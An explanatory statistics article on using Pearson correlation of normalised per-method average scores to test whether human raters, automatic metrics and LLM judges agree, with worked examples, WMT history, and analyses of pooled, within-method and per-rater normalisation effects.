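# Pearson correlation of normalised scores as a check on agreement between evaluators across generation methods

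## What does the check compute?

Researchers who build systems that translate, summarise or answer questions need to know which system works best. Few of these tasks come with an answer key, so a person or a program has to judge the outputs. Expert judgement takes a lot of time. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, used 225 hours of expert time to rate four systems on 50 tasks. A formula or a language model can score the same outputs much faster, but its scores are of little use if they are unrelated to the experts' scores.

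A common way to test whether two evaluators agree is to have both score the same outputs, put the scores on a common scale, average each evaluator's scores for each system, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Researchers then report a value near 1 as evidence that the evaluators agree.

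### From outputs to a single number

An *evaluator* is whoever or whatever scores the outputs. It can be a person, a panel, an automatic metric (such as a formula that compares a text with a reference text) or an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. A *generation method* is whatever produces the outputs. It may be a whole commercial system, but two prompts given to the same model also count as two methods. An *item* is one task or question for which every method produces an output.

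Each evaluator therefore fills in a grid with a row for every item and a column for every method. With 24 items and 12 methods, each grid has 288 cells. *FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two grids of this size to check an LLM judge against human reviewers on questions about cancer research. The study is a convenient example for following the four steps.

First, three reviewers independently rated each answer in half-point steps on up to five criteria, such as correctness and whether the cited sources supported the claims. Wei and colleagues averaged these ratings into one human score per answer. The LLM judge considered the same criteria but gave a single overall score from 0 to 5.

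The second step is to *normalise* the scores, which means putting both evaluators' scores on a common scale. Wei and colleagues needed little normalisation because both of their scales already ran from 0 to 5. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had human ratings from 1 to 5 and judge ratings from 0 to 1, and rescaled the judge's ratings linearly to run from 1 to 5. Another option is to *standardise* the scores, which means subtracting an evaluator's average from each of its scores and dividing by its standard deviation (the typical distance of its scores from that average). A standardised score of 1.5 is then one and a half standard deviations above that evaluator's average. Some metrics also need their sign reversed because they count errors, so a lower score is better.

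The third step is to average each evaluator's scores in each method's column, which gives one *method mean* per evaluator for each method. In the *FindLink* comparison, this reduced 288 pairs of scores to 12 pairs of means. The method the paper is named after had a mean of 4.40 from the reviewers and 4.19 from the judge, and the weakest of the twelve had 0.29 and 0.42.

The last step is to correlate the 12 human means with the 12 judge means. The result was 0.958.

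This is an *across-method correlation*: each method contributes one point, regardless of how many outputs it has. The same two grids can also be used to compute a *pooled correlation*, which treats every individual output as a point and ignores which method or item it came from, or a *within-method correlation*, which uses only one method's outputs and so measures whether the evaluators agree on which of them are better or worse. These correlations can differ on the same data, which is why some papers report on methods and individual outputs separately. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared two LLM judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, over nine methods on 50 questions. The paper's main method scored +15.25% under one judge and +15.42% under the other, but the judges agreed less closely on individual comparisons.

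### The formula and a worked example

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the first evaluator's means for the n methods, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the second evaluator's. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of those two lists. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means "add up over all the methods". In words: for each method, take how far it lies above or below the first evaluator's average, do the same for the second evaluator, and multiply the two distances. Add up these products. Then divide by a figure that reflects how widely each evaluator's means spread out.

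Each product in the numerator is positive when both evaluators score a method on the same side of their own averages, and negative when one scores it above and the other below. The sum is therefore large when the two lists rise and fall together. The division removes the units and keeps r between −1 and 1. It reaches either limit only when all the points lie exactly on a straight line, which rises for 1 and falls for −1. If either evaluator gives every method the same mean, the denominator is zero and r is undefined.

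Suppose two evaluators score five methods, A to E. Evaluator 1 uses a scale from 0 to 10, and evaluator 2 uses a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Evaluator 1's mean | Evaluator 2's mean | Distance from 1's average | Distance from 2's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | −4 | −40 | 160 |
| B | 6 | 70 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 60 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 80 | +1 | +20 | 20 |
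| E | 8 | 70 | +2 | +10 | 20 |

Evaluator 1's five means average 6 and evaluator 2's average 60, which gives the distances in the fourth and fifth columns. The products add up to 200. For the bottom of the fraction, evaluator 1's squared distances are 16, 0, 1, 1 and 4, which make 22, and evaluator 2's are 1600, 100, 0, 400 and 100, which make 2200. The square root of 22 × 2200 is 220. So

r = 200 / 220 ≈ 0.91

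The table shows the means on their original scales. Dividing evaluator 1's means by 10 and evaluator 2's by 100 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the correlation at 0.91.

### Where the check comes from

The calculation became standard in machine translation, where researchers have long needed a quick substitute for human raters. An early example is in *BLEU*, the 2002 paper in which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. They had two groups of ten people rate Chinese-to-English translations from 1 to 5. The translations came from three commercial programs and two human translators, which the paper treated as five "systems". One group consisted of native English speakers, who judged only how well the text read. The other consisted of native Chinese speakers living in the United States.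 Across the five systems, BLEU's scores correlated at 0.99 with the first group's ratings and at 0.96 with the second's. Papineni and colleagues also rescaled all three sets of scores by their range, from the worst system to the best, to plot them on one chart.

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT, later a conference) ran a yearly contest for such metrics from 2007, called the metrics task. The organisers gave research groups the translations from that year's competing systems, the groups scored them with their metrics, and the organisers compared each metric's scores with human scores for the same systems. Their main measure was at first Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank before computing the correlation. They added Pearson as a secondary measure in 2013 and made it the main one in 2014.

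Macháček and Bojar (2014), in *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*, explained the switch from rank correlation to Pearson correlation. Competing systems often had very similar human scores, so even a good metric would sometimes put two of them in the wrong order. Rank correlation penalises a metric as much for swapping neighbours with scores of 7.0 and 7.1 as for swapping neighbours with scores of 3 and 7, which Macháček and Bojar thought unfair. Pearson correlation takes the size of the gaps into account. It also rewards a straight-line relation in particular, but they judged this harmless because the systems were of comparable quality and metrics would probably behave linearly over so small a range. They computed one r for each metric and translation direction, with between 5 and 18 systems per direction.

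In 2014, annotators ranked five translations of a sentence against each other, and the organisers turned the rankings into a human score for each system. By 2016, WMT had added a second kind of human score, described in *Results of the WMT16 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and colleagues, 2016). Workers rated sentences one at a time for how well they conveyed the meaning, and the organisers standardised each worker's ratings and averaged them for each system. All four steps were then in place on the human side. Later work on the WMT data, notably *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), examined how outlying systems affect r and turned to comparing systems in pairs.

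Researchers now use the same calculation to validate LLM judges. Du and colleagues define an "Overall Pearson Correlation" between two lists of average scores per model, one from their judge and one from human experts, and report 99.54% (r = 0.9954) over four research agents. The *FindLink* figure of 0.958 over twelve systems is the same kind of correlation. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which tests models on Japan's national school assessment, compared the share of open-ended answers that two human markers accepted with the share that GPT-4o accepted. The correlation across models was 0.899 in science. The calculation can also compare LLM judges with each other. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark scored by five LLM judges, estimated each model's ability separately under each judge, using a statistical model rather than plain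 averages. The correlation between these estimates averaged 0.996 over the ten pairs of judges.

### Three questions behind one number

A reader may take a reported r = 0.91 as the answer to any of three questions, and the intended question varies from paper to paper.

One question is whether the evaluators put the methods in the same order. The Japanese school benchmark takes its correlation as a sign that GPT-4o "largely preserves model rank ordering". In the worked example, both evaluators put A last, but evaluator 1 puts E first and evaluator 2 puts D first. Of the ten pairs among the five methods, the evaluators order six the same way and two (B and C, D and E) in opposite ways. In each of the other two pairs, one evaluator has a tie.

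Another question is whether the evaluators give the same scores, which is the strict meaning of *agreement*. Du and colleagues come close to this meaning when they write that their correlation shows "how well our framework's absolute scoring aligns with human evaluation", although elsewhere they advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences rather than absolute values. When both scales in the example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the evaluators give A the same mean, 0.2, and differ by 0.1 on each of the other four methods. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, treats correlation as a measure of whether a judge preserves the relative ordering of the experts' scores, and agreement statistics as a measure of whether it assigns the same labels. It recommends interpreting the two separately.

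The third question is whether the evaluators are accurate. *Accuracy* here means how closely an evaluator's scores follow the quality they are meant to measure, such as how correct the translations are or how well the reports answer the question. The correlation is computed only from the two sets of scores, the x's and the y's, so it can measure accuracy only if the researchers have grounds to treat one evaluator as the standard. Papineni and colleagues treated their twenty raters as the standard when they tested how well BLEU predicted the raters' judgements. The five judges in *GIM* are all language models, and a correlation of 0.996 between them does not show which of them, if any, should be the standard.

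## When does correlating method averages test agreement?

The right correlation to compute depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose a company wants to buy one of several translation systems and plans to compare their average scores from an LLM judge. It needs a judge whose method means rise and fall with those of expert translators, which is what the across-method correlation measures. Now suppose the company has bought a system, has it translate every document four times, and wants the judge to pick the best version. All four versions come from the same method, so method means can't distinguish them. The judge has to tell that method's better outputs from its worse ones, and the within-method correlation is a closer measure of that ability.

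The pooled correlation mixes differences between methods with differences between outputs, so it does not fit either decision cleanly.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026), which tested how well 20 language models fill gaps in stories, calls the across-method correlation "system-level". It also reports a "sample-level" correlation, which is calculated by correlating the two evaluators' scores across the models for each item, then averaging over all items. This measures whether the evaluators agree on which model did better on a given item.

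### What goes into the pooled correlation

The pooled correlation can be written as a weighted sum of the other two. Each score is the mean of its method plus the output's deviation from that mean. Within each method the deviations add up to zero, so over the whole set they are uncorrelated with the method means. An evaluator's total variance is therefore the variance of the method means plus the variance of the deviations. The share that lies between methods is η² (eta squared). If η² is 0.1, differences between methods account for a tenth of the variance in that evaluator's scores.

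The covariance between two evaluators X and Y splits in the same way:

covariance of scores = covariance of method means + covariance of deviations

To turn this into correlations, divide by the standard deviations of the two evaluators' scores. X's method means have a standard deviation ηX times that of X's scores, and X's deviations have one √(1 − ηX²) times as large. The same holds for Y, which gives

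pooled r = ηX·ηY·r(between) + √((1 − ηX²)(1 − ηY²))·r(within)

Here r(between) is the across-method correlation, and r(within) is the correlation between the two evaluators' deviations, pooled over all methods. The formula is exact when every method has the same number of outputs.

Suppose η² is 0.1 for both evaluators, the across-method correlation is 0.9 and the within-method correlation is 0.2. Then

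pooled r = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27

Someone who saw only the pooled r of 0.27 might discard a judge that puts the methods in almost the right order. Pooled r can also be misleadingly high. If the methods differed enough to make η² 0.8, the same two correlations would give a pooled r of 0.76, although the evaluators would still barely agree on which of a method's outputs are better.

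The sociologist William Robinson drew attention to this gap in a 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. An ecological correlation uses figures for whole groups, such as the populations of regions, and Robinson warned against using it in place of a correlation between individuals. The across-method correlation is ecological in this sense because each method is a group of outputs, represented only by its average scores.

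Researchers can also do the reverse and use a pooled correlation to justify a ranking of methods. Hossain and colleagues had two people rate 300 randomly chosen outputs and compared their ratings with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlations averaged 0.60 with one person and 0.56 with the other. On that basis they used the judge to score all 20 models, 19 of which averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 out of 5 under one standard prompt. The 300 outputs could show whether the judge roughly follows human ratings of single outputs, but not whether people would rank such closely spaced models in the same order. When Hossain and colleagues rescored two pairs of models with a second LLM judge, the gap in one pair stayed nearly the same and the order in the other pair flipped.

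### The same scores at three levels

Few papers report one set of scores at several levels. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) do so for AI-written research ideas in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*. They ran seven idea-generation methods, each with two language models, on 40 topics, with up to five ideas per topic. Three LLM judges rated every idea for originality, clarity and feasibility. In a separate step, the same judges read up to ten related papers and rated how much of the idea's methodology researchers had already applied to the problem. Yu and colleagues reversed this rating to get a "methodological novelty" score and computed its rank correlation with each of the other ratings.

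| What each point is | Points | Novelty and originality | Novelty and clarity | Novelty and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 2,708 | 0.35 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| One method and model on one topic | 560 | 0.44 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| One method and model over all topics | 14 | 0.79 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

The correlation between novelty and originality rises from 0.35 in the top row to 0.79 in the bottom row. These are different criteria, so even flawless judges need not reach 1. Seen alone, 0.79 would suggest that the two ratings are nearly interchangeable, and 0.35 that they are loosely related. The higher figure is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the rating that needs no literature search would favour the same methods as the other rating, while the lower one is relevant to someone choosing a single idea.

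In the clarity column, novelty and clarity are almost unrelated for single ideas, but the correlation between their method averages is −0.56. Some methods may happen to produce ideas that are both more novel and harder to follow. This is more likely than judges marking down clearly written ideas as less novel, which the idea-level correlation barely supports. The correlation between averages also uses only fourteen points, from seven methods.

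### Picking the best of several outputs

A pooled correlation can look good even when an evaluator is of little use for picking outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and each response also had a reference score. Over all the responses, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.47.

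Landesberg then had the judge choose the best of the four responses to each prompt. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and always choosing the response with the highest reference score scores 100%, the judge scored 21.0%. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The formula above explains the gap if we group responses by prompt instead of by method. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, and its weight in the formula is √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.22. So only about 0.06 of the 0.47 came from agreement on which response to a prompt was better. The rest came from agreement on which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores,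 and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, also had higher correlations overall than within prompts. Of these, GPT-5.2 had the highest within-prompt correlation, 0.70, and achieved the largest share of the possible gain, 69.4%. In a separate test, adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main set raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at distinguishing between the original four responses.

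One of Landesberg's smaller experiments complicates the advice to use the within-method correlation for choosing outputs. A single model answered 24 prompts four times each, and GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of a stronger LLM judge. That is a fairly high within-method correlation, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.29, and choosing answers by GPT-4.1-mini's scores achieved just 2.2% of the possible gain. These figures are rough, with only 24 prompts, but they illustrate that two evaluators can agree about one method's outputs mainly because they agree on which items are hard. To choose among several outputs for one item, researchers should compute the correlation within each item.

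Landesberg accepts that overall correlations can suit the comparison of whole models, which seems too generous when the correlation is pooled. In the main data set, most of the variance lies between prompts, so the correlation of 0.47 gives little information about whether the judge would rank the models correctly either. Averaging each model's scores before correlating them would test that directly.

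### When each point is a method on a task

Some papers that correlate averages have several for each method. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that handle both text and images produce harmful content. To check their three LLM judges, they had people rate outputs from three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen) on seven tasks, such as editing a picture or answering a question about one. Qwen could not do one task, which left 20 combinations of model and task. Across these 20 combinations, the average human rating and the average judge rating correlated at 0.962. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.961 to 0.989.

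If some tasks led every model to produce more harmful content than other tasks did, both evaluators' averages would rise and fall with the task. Pooling over tasks could then produce a high correlation even if the evaluators disagreed about which model was safest.

Lee and colleagues publish all 20 pairs of averages, so the source of their 0.962 correlation can be checked. Differences between the three models account for about 81% of the variance in the human averages, and differences between tasks for only about 7%. Most of the remainder reflects tasks that were unusually risky for one model. The high correlation therefore did not come from some tasks being easier than others. In the formula, with models as the groups, differences between models contribute about 0.77 of the 0.962, and differences between tasks within a model contribute about 0.19. The correlation is still about 0.855 after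 each model's own average is subtracted.

When computed separately for each model, the correlation is 0.93 for GPT-5, 0.85 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.36 for Qwen. Qwen's average human scores ranged only from 1.87 to 2.14 across tasks, on a scale that ends at 3, so the judges had little variation to track.

The larger problem is that the 20 points come from only three models. Both evaluators rated GPT-5 the safest, Gemini 2.5 next and Qwen the least safe, and the three models' averages correlate at almost exactly 1. That is a sample of only three for testing whether the judges can rank models. Lee and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001, which assumes that the 20 points are independent, but seven points from the same model are not independent of each other.

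### A crude evaluator that ranks methods well

An evaluator can make many mistakes on single outputs and still rank methods almost perfectly. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024), for example, nine language models answered 400 trivia questions. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, are out of date, but the result does not depend on how capable they were. People, several LLM judges and two simple programs marked each answer right or wrong. One program, "contains", marked an answer right if it included a reference answer word for word.

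Thakur and colleagues measured agreement on single answers with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The contains evaluator scored 0.64, against 0.88 for the best LLM judges. It rejected many correct answers that used other words, and its averages were about 15 percentage points below the human ones. Yet its ranking of the nine models matched the human ranking except that two neighbours near the bottom were swapped, and the Pearson correlation between its averages and the human ones is about 0.96. Thakur and colleagues also drew five random sets of six models and computed the rank correlation with the human ranking in each. The mean was 0.99 for contains and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, one of the LLM judges with a π of 0.88.

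Contains did well because it was too strict with every model to a fairly similar degree. A penalty that is the same for all methods leaves their order and spacing unchanged. The other program, which required the whole answer to match a reference exactly, did much worse, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67, because its strictness varied by model. Chat models tend to wrap an answer in a sentence, and Llama 2 13B, a chat model, scored 0.25% with this program and 56.5% with human evaluators. Whether an evaluator can rank methods depends less on how many errors it makes than on whether those errors are spread evenly across methods.

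### Both evaluators see the same lucky sample

In most of these comparisons, both evaluators score the same outputs, which can produce a sizeable correlation between method means even when the methods do not differ.

If several methods are exactly equal in quality and each has 20 outputs that vary in quality, some methods will by chance have a better set than others. Both evaluators score the same outputs, so both will tend to give those methods higher averages.

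Let the variance in quality between a method's outputs be σ², and let each evaluator add its own random error, also with variance σ². The luck in a method's 20 outputs then contributes σ²/20 to the variance of its mean, and the evaluator's error contributes another σ²/20. Only the luck is common to both evaluators, so the expected correlation is about

(σ²/20) / (σ²/20 + σ²/20) = 0.5

The number of outputs per method cancels out of the correlation. With 2,000 outputs per method, the methods' averages would be far closer together, but the correlation between the evaluators would still be about 0.5. This is also the within-method correlation, because when the methods are equal, the evaluators can agree only on differences between individual outputs.

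If the methods' true averages differ with a variance of σ²/10, the expected correlation with 20 outputs per method is about 0.75 when both evaluators score the same outputs, and 0.50 when each scores its own separate sample. With 200 outputs per method, the figures are 0.95 and 0.91. Shared luck therefore matters most when the methods are close in quality and the samples are small. In the *FindLink* comparison, the systems' averages were so far apart that shared luck probably added very little to the correlation.

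In Yu and colleagues' data, the correlation between novelty and originality rises from 0.35 for single ideas to 0.79 for method averages. By the same calculation, averaging would have left the correlation roughly unchanged if the methods had all been equally good. The rise suggests that the methods differ in something that affects both ratings, although this could reflect a shared bias, such as a taste for a certain style.

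Whether to count shared luck as agreement depends on the purpose. If the only aim is to replace one evaluator with the other on the same outputs, it is enough that they agree about those outputs. But this agreement does not show that they would prefer the same methods on new outputs. To test that, researchers can split the items at random into two halves and have each evaluator score every method on a different half. If the methods are equally good, the expected correlation is then about zero. The drawback is that each mean is based on half as many outputs.

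### Conditions for a meaningful test

An across-method correlation can mislead, even when computed on many outputs, if the methods don't resemble those the evaluator will later have to compare. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) compared LLM judges with human studies that other researchers had repeated. One of these studies covered summaries of basketball games, and its "systems" included human-written texts and a simple template program. In every evaluation but one, the human texts came first and the template came last on all three criteria. A judge can rank those two correctly and still be no help to someone choosing between two similar neural systems. Landesberg's unhelpful responses illustrate the same problem. A later section covers how far such extremes can drive the correlation.

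Evaluators should not know which method produced an output. Someone who expects a famous system to do well may raise all of its scores a little, and averaging does not remove an error that affects every output of a method. If both evaluators have the same expectation, their method means will correlate for that reason alone. Hiding the names may not be enough for an LLM judge, which may favour text like its own. Yu and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of their judging panel because it had generated many of the ideas.

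The evaluators should also be blind to each other's scores. A person who sees the judge's 4 out of 5 before rating an answer may give it a 4 too, and the correlation then partly measures the judge's influence on the person.

All methods should be scored on the same items. Otherwise a method with easier items gets higher averages from both evaluators, and the correlation rises without any agreement about the methods themselves. *UniSAFE* is a mild example, because one task is missing for Qwen. People rated GPT-5's outputs more harmful on that task than on any other, and leaving it out lowers GPT-5's human average from 0.95 to 0.87. The order of the three models stays the same, but it could change if their averages were closer.

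Finally, the relation between the two sets of means should be roughly linear. Suppose experts give five methods averages of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while an overly lenient judge gives them 1, 4, 4.8, 4.9 and 5. The order is identical, so a rank correlation would be 1, but r is only 0.83. A plot of the method means would show the curve. It matters whether a low r comes from a curve or from different rankings, because rescaling the scores can straighten a curve, but no rescaling that preserves each evaluator's order can make different rankings agree.

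## What does normalising the scores change?

The most common kinds of normalisation don't change the across-method correlation. Subtracting one number from all of an evaluator's scores and dividing the results by a positive number leaves r the same. But r can change when researchers use different numbers for different items, raters or methods, alter the relative sizes of the gaps between scores (as ranking does), or divide both evaluators' scores by something the two have in common.

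### Why most rescaling leaves r the same

Replace each of the first evaluator's means xᵢ with a + b·xᵢ, where a is any number and b is positive. The average of the means becomes a + b·x̄, so each method's distance from the average becomes

(a + b·xᵢ) − (a + b·x̄) = b(xᵢ − x̄)

If each of the first evaluator's means x is replaced by a + bx, and each of the second's means y by c + dy, with b and d positive, r stays the same. The constants a and c drop out because r depends only on how far each mean is from that evaluator's average. The sum in the numerator becomes bd times as large. In the denominator, the two sums of squares become b² and d² times as large, so the square root of their product also becomes bd times as large, and the factors cancel. If b were negative, r would change sign but not size.

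Rescaling an evaluator's individual scores also gives the same result as rescaling the method means, because the average of a + b·score is a + b·(average score). This holds only if the same a and b apply to all of that evaluator's scores.

Three familiar kinds of normalisation have this form. One divides by the length of the scale. *Min–max* normalisation subtracts the lowest method mean and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest. The third turns the means into *z-scores*, another name for standardised scores. Applied to the five methods of the worked example, they give these pairs of means (evaluator 1, then evaluator 2):

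| Method | Original | Divided by scale length | Min–max | z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 20 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 and 0 | −1.91 and −1.91 |
| B | 6 and 70 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0 and 0.48 |
| C | 7 and 60 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.83 and 0.67 | 0.48 and 0 |
| D | 7 and 80 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.83 and 1 | 0.48 and 0.95 |
| E | 8 and 70 | 0.80 and 0.70 | 1 and 0.83 | 0.95 and 0.48 |

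The correlation is 0.91 in every column. Min–max values and z-scores are harder to compare across studies because they depend on which methods the researchers included. Method B's 0.67 would change if someone added a method worse than A.

In recent work on making safety tests of AI models more realistic, LLM judges read test transcripts and rated from 1 to 10 how much the model mentioned being evaluated. The researchers then applied a typical rescaling, converting each rating x to (x − 1)/9, which runs from 0 to 1. This is a + b·x with a = −1/9 and b = 1/9. Dividing by 10 instead would have given scores from 0.1 to 1 and different averages, but the same correlation with any other set of scores.

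The researchers also averaged the ratings of two LLM judges, and the choice of scale can affect that average. If one judge's ratings vary between 1 and 10 and the other's stay between 4 and 6, the average mostly follows the first judge. Standardising each judge's ratings before averaging gives the two roughly equal influence, which can change how the combined score correlates with human ratings. The same applies to an evaluator that adds up scores on several criteria.

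### What z-scores remove

After z-scoring, each evaluator's method means have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then simply the average product of the two evaluators' z-scores. (Soch (2021), in *Correlation coefficient in terms of standard scores*, gives a version that divides by n − 1 instead of n, both in the standard deviations and in the final average.)

This leads to a useful identity. Write u for the first evaluator's z-scores and v for the second's. The average squared difference between them is

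average of (u − v)² = average of u² + average of v² − 2 × average of u·v = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

In the worked example, the z-scores are equal for method A and differ by about 0.48 for each of the other four methods. The squared differences average 0.18, which is 2 × (1 − r) with r = 0.91. When r is 1, this average is zero, so the two sets of z-scores are identical. *Many Faces of the Correlation Coefficient* describes r as a measure of "closeness to identity of the standardized variables".

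Once both sets of means are z-scored, a small average difference between them is not further evidence of agreement, because r determines its size. The difference does help in judging how good a given r is. A typical difference, in standard deviations, is the square root of 2(1 − r), which is 0.42 for an r of 0.91 and 0.14 for an r of 0.99.

Z-scores don't show differences in level, because subtracting each evaluator's average removes them. Suppose people give three methods averages of 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, while an LLM judge gives them 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. The judge rates everything highly and barely separates the methods, yet both evaluators' z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* reports a real case somewhat like this, in which an LLM judge broadly followed the direction of human ratings across five models but differed substantially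 in the size of its scores. Detecting such a difference requires comparing the scores on a meaningful common scale, and a later section covers measures that do this.

### A separate scale for each item

Researchers sometimes normalise each item on its own, because some items are harder than others or produce a wider range of scores. This can change which method comes first. Suppose one evaluator scores three methods on two items:

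| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item one, original | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Item two, original | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| **Mean of original scores** | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Item one, min–max | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item two, min–max | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Mean of min–max scores** | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Method 3 ranks above method 2 on the original means but below it on the normalised means. The scores on item one span one point and those on item two span eight, so after min–max normalisation a point on item one counts eight times as much as a point on item two. Method 2's small lead on item one therefore outweighs its large deficit on item two.

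The correlation with another evaluator changes too. Suppose a second evaluator gives the methods 3, 5.5 and 7 on both items. The two evaluators' original means are identical, so r is 1. If we normalise both evaluators' scores item by item, r falls to 0.76.

Only the division causes this. If every method has an output for every item, subtracting an item's average takes the same amount off every method's total, and r stays as it was. (The pooled correlation does change, because subtracting item averages removes the agreement about which items are hard.)

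Dividing by each item's range makes sense when the ranges differ for reasons unrelated to quality, as when a benchmark marks some tasks out of 5 and others out of 100. It makes less sense when all items use the same scale. A narrow range may then mean that the methods did about equally well on that item, and dividing by it enlarges small differences that may be mostly noise. If all methods tie on an item, the range is zero and the division is impossible.

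### A separate scale for each rater

Human scores often come from a group of raters who each score part of the outputs. Some raters are more lenient than others, so a method could get a high average just because lenient raters scored it. Standardising each rater's scores before averaging is meant to correct this. It works well if every rater has scored a similar mix of methods, because differences between the raters' averages then mostly reflect leniency.

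If the raters scored different methods, standardising each rater's scores can remove real differences in quality. Suppose two equally strict raters score two methods each. One gives A an 8 and B a 6, and the other gives C a 4 and D a 2. After standardising, A and C both have +1, and B and D both have −1. C now scores higher than B, although B was originally two points ahead. An LLM judge that gave the same scores as the raters would correlate perfectly with the original ratings but at only 0.45 with the standardised ones.

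Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, illustrates the problem with batches of four translations. In a batch with scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If the other three scores are 0, 25 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. A translation therefore gets a higher normalised score when the others in its batch are worse.

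Knowles then looked for this effect in WMT's human evaluations of translation systems from 2018 to 2020. In one format, raters scored separate sentences, and almost every batch included output from all the systems. In another, which WMT introduced in 2019, raters scored every sentence of a document translated by one system before moving on to the next document. A batch had about 100 sentences, but documents often had more than ten sentences and there were often ten or more systems, so many batches could not include every system.

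Deleting one system from the data can change the order of the others, so standardising does more than remove leniency. When Knowles deleted the lowest-ranked system and recomputed the z-scores, the order of the remaining systems changed in 18 of the 25 rankings that used whole documents, but in only 4 of the 21 that used separate sentences. Deleting the highest-ranked system instead changed the order in 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings.

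Many of these changes were swaps between systems with similar scores, but some were larger. The 2020 English–German evaluation included human translations alongside the machine systems. When Knowles halved the scores of the human translations, the system PROMT_NMT went from slightly below AFRL to significantly above it, although the raw scores of both stayed the same. WMT correlates automatic metrics with these standardised averages, so such changes also affect the r it reports for each metric.

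Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, report a more favourable result for standardising scores. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators and simulated repeated studies by drawing different subsets. They then measured how often one study's ranking reproduced all the significant differences found in another. Standardising each rater's scores made the rankings more repeatable. The gain was often modest when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document and the raters had equal workloads, and larger otherwise. Riley and colleagues therefore make only a weak recommendation to standardise, since it helps most in poorly designed studies.

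The two papers' findings on standardising probably differ because the raters got their material in different ways. In the simulations without grouping, each rater received a random selection of documents and systems, so a rater with a low average was probably strict. In WMT's document format, a batch contained only a few documents, and some of the data did not identify the rater, so WMT standardised each batch separately. A low average could then easily mean that the batch had weak systems or hard documents, which is probably why Knowles found that standardising causes trouble in unbalanced designs. Riley and colleagues also measured whether rankings were repeatable, and they acknowledge that a more repeatable ranking could still be further from the true one.

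The safest design is to have each rater score all methods on the same items. A lenient rater then raises every method's score by the same amount, and standardising hardly matters unless some raters use a much wider range than others. Where this is impractical, Knowles suggests giving all raters a common set of outputs and using only that set to estimate each rater's average and standard deviation. WMT collected such common ratings in 2022. *Calibration and Context in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* used them to compare how people use the scale and found that small features of the rating interface can influence their behaviour, so a rater's average and spread may change from one study to the next.

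### A separate scale for each method

Standardising within each method makes the check impossible. It subtracts each method's average from its scores, so every method mean becomes zero and r is undefined. A computer may still print a value because rounding errors leave the means slightly off zero, but that value is meaningless.

The effect of min–max normalisation within each method is easier to overlook because the methods' means can still differ. A method with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and one with scores of 7, 8 and 9 both have a mean of 0.5 after normalisation. The new mean shows only where a method's average score lies between its own lowest and highest scores.

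Either transformation is suitable for studying whether evaluators agree about a single method's outputs, and standardising within methods is a common way to compute the within-method correlation.

### Ranks, rounding, clipping and win rates

The transformations so far use only addition and multiplication. Others change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which can change r even when they are applied in the same way to every score.

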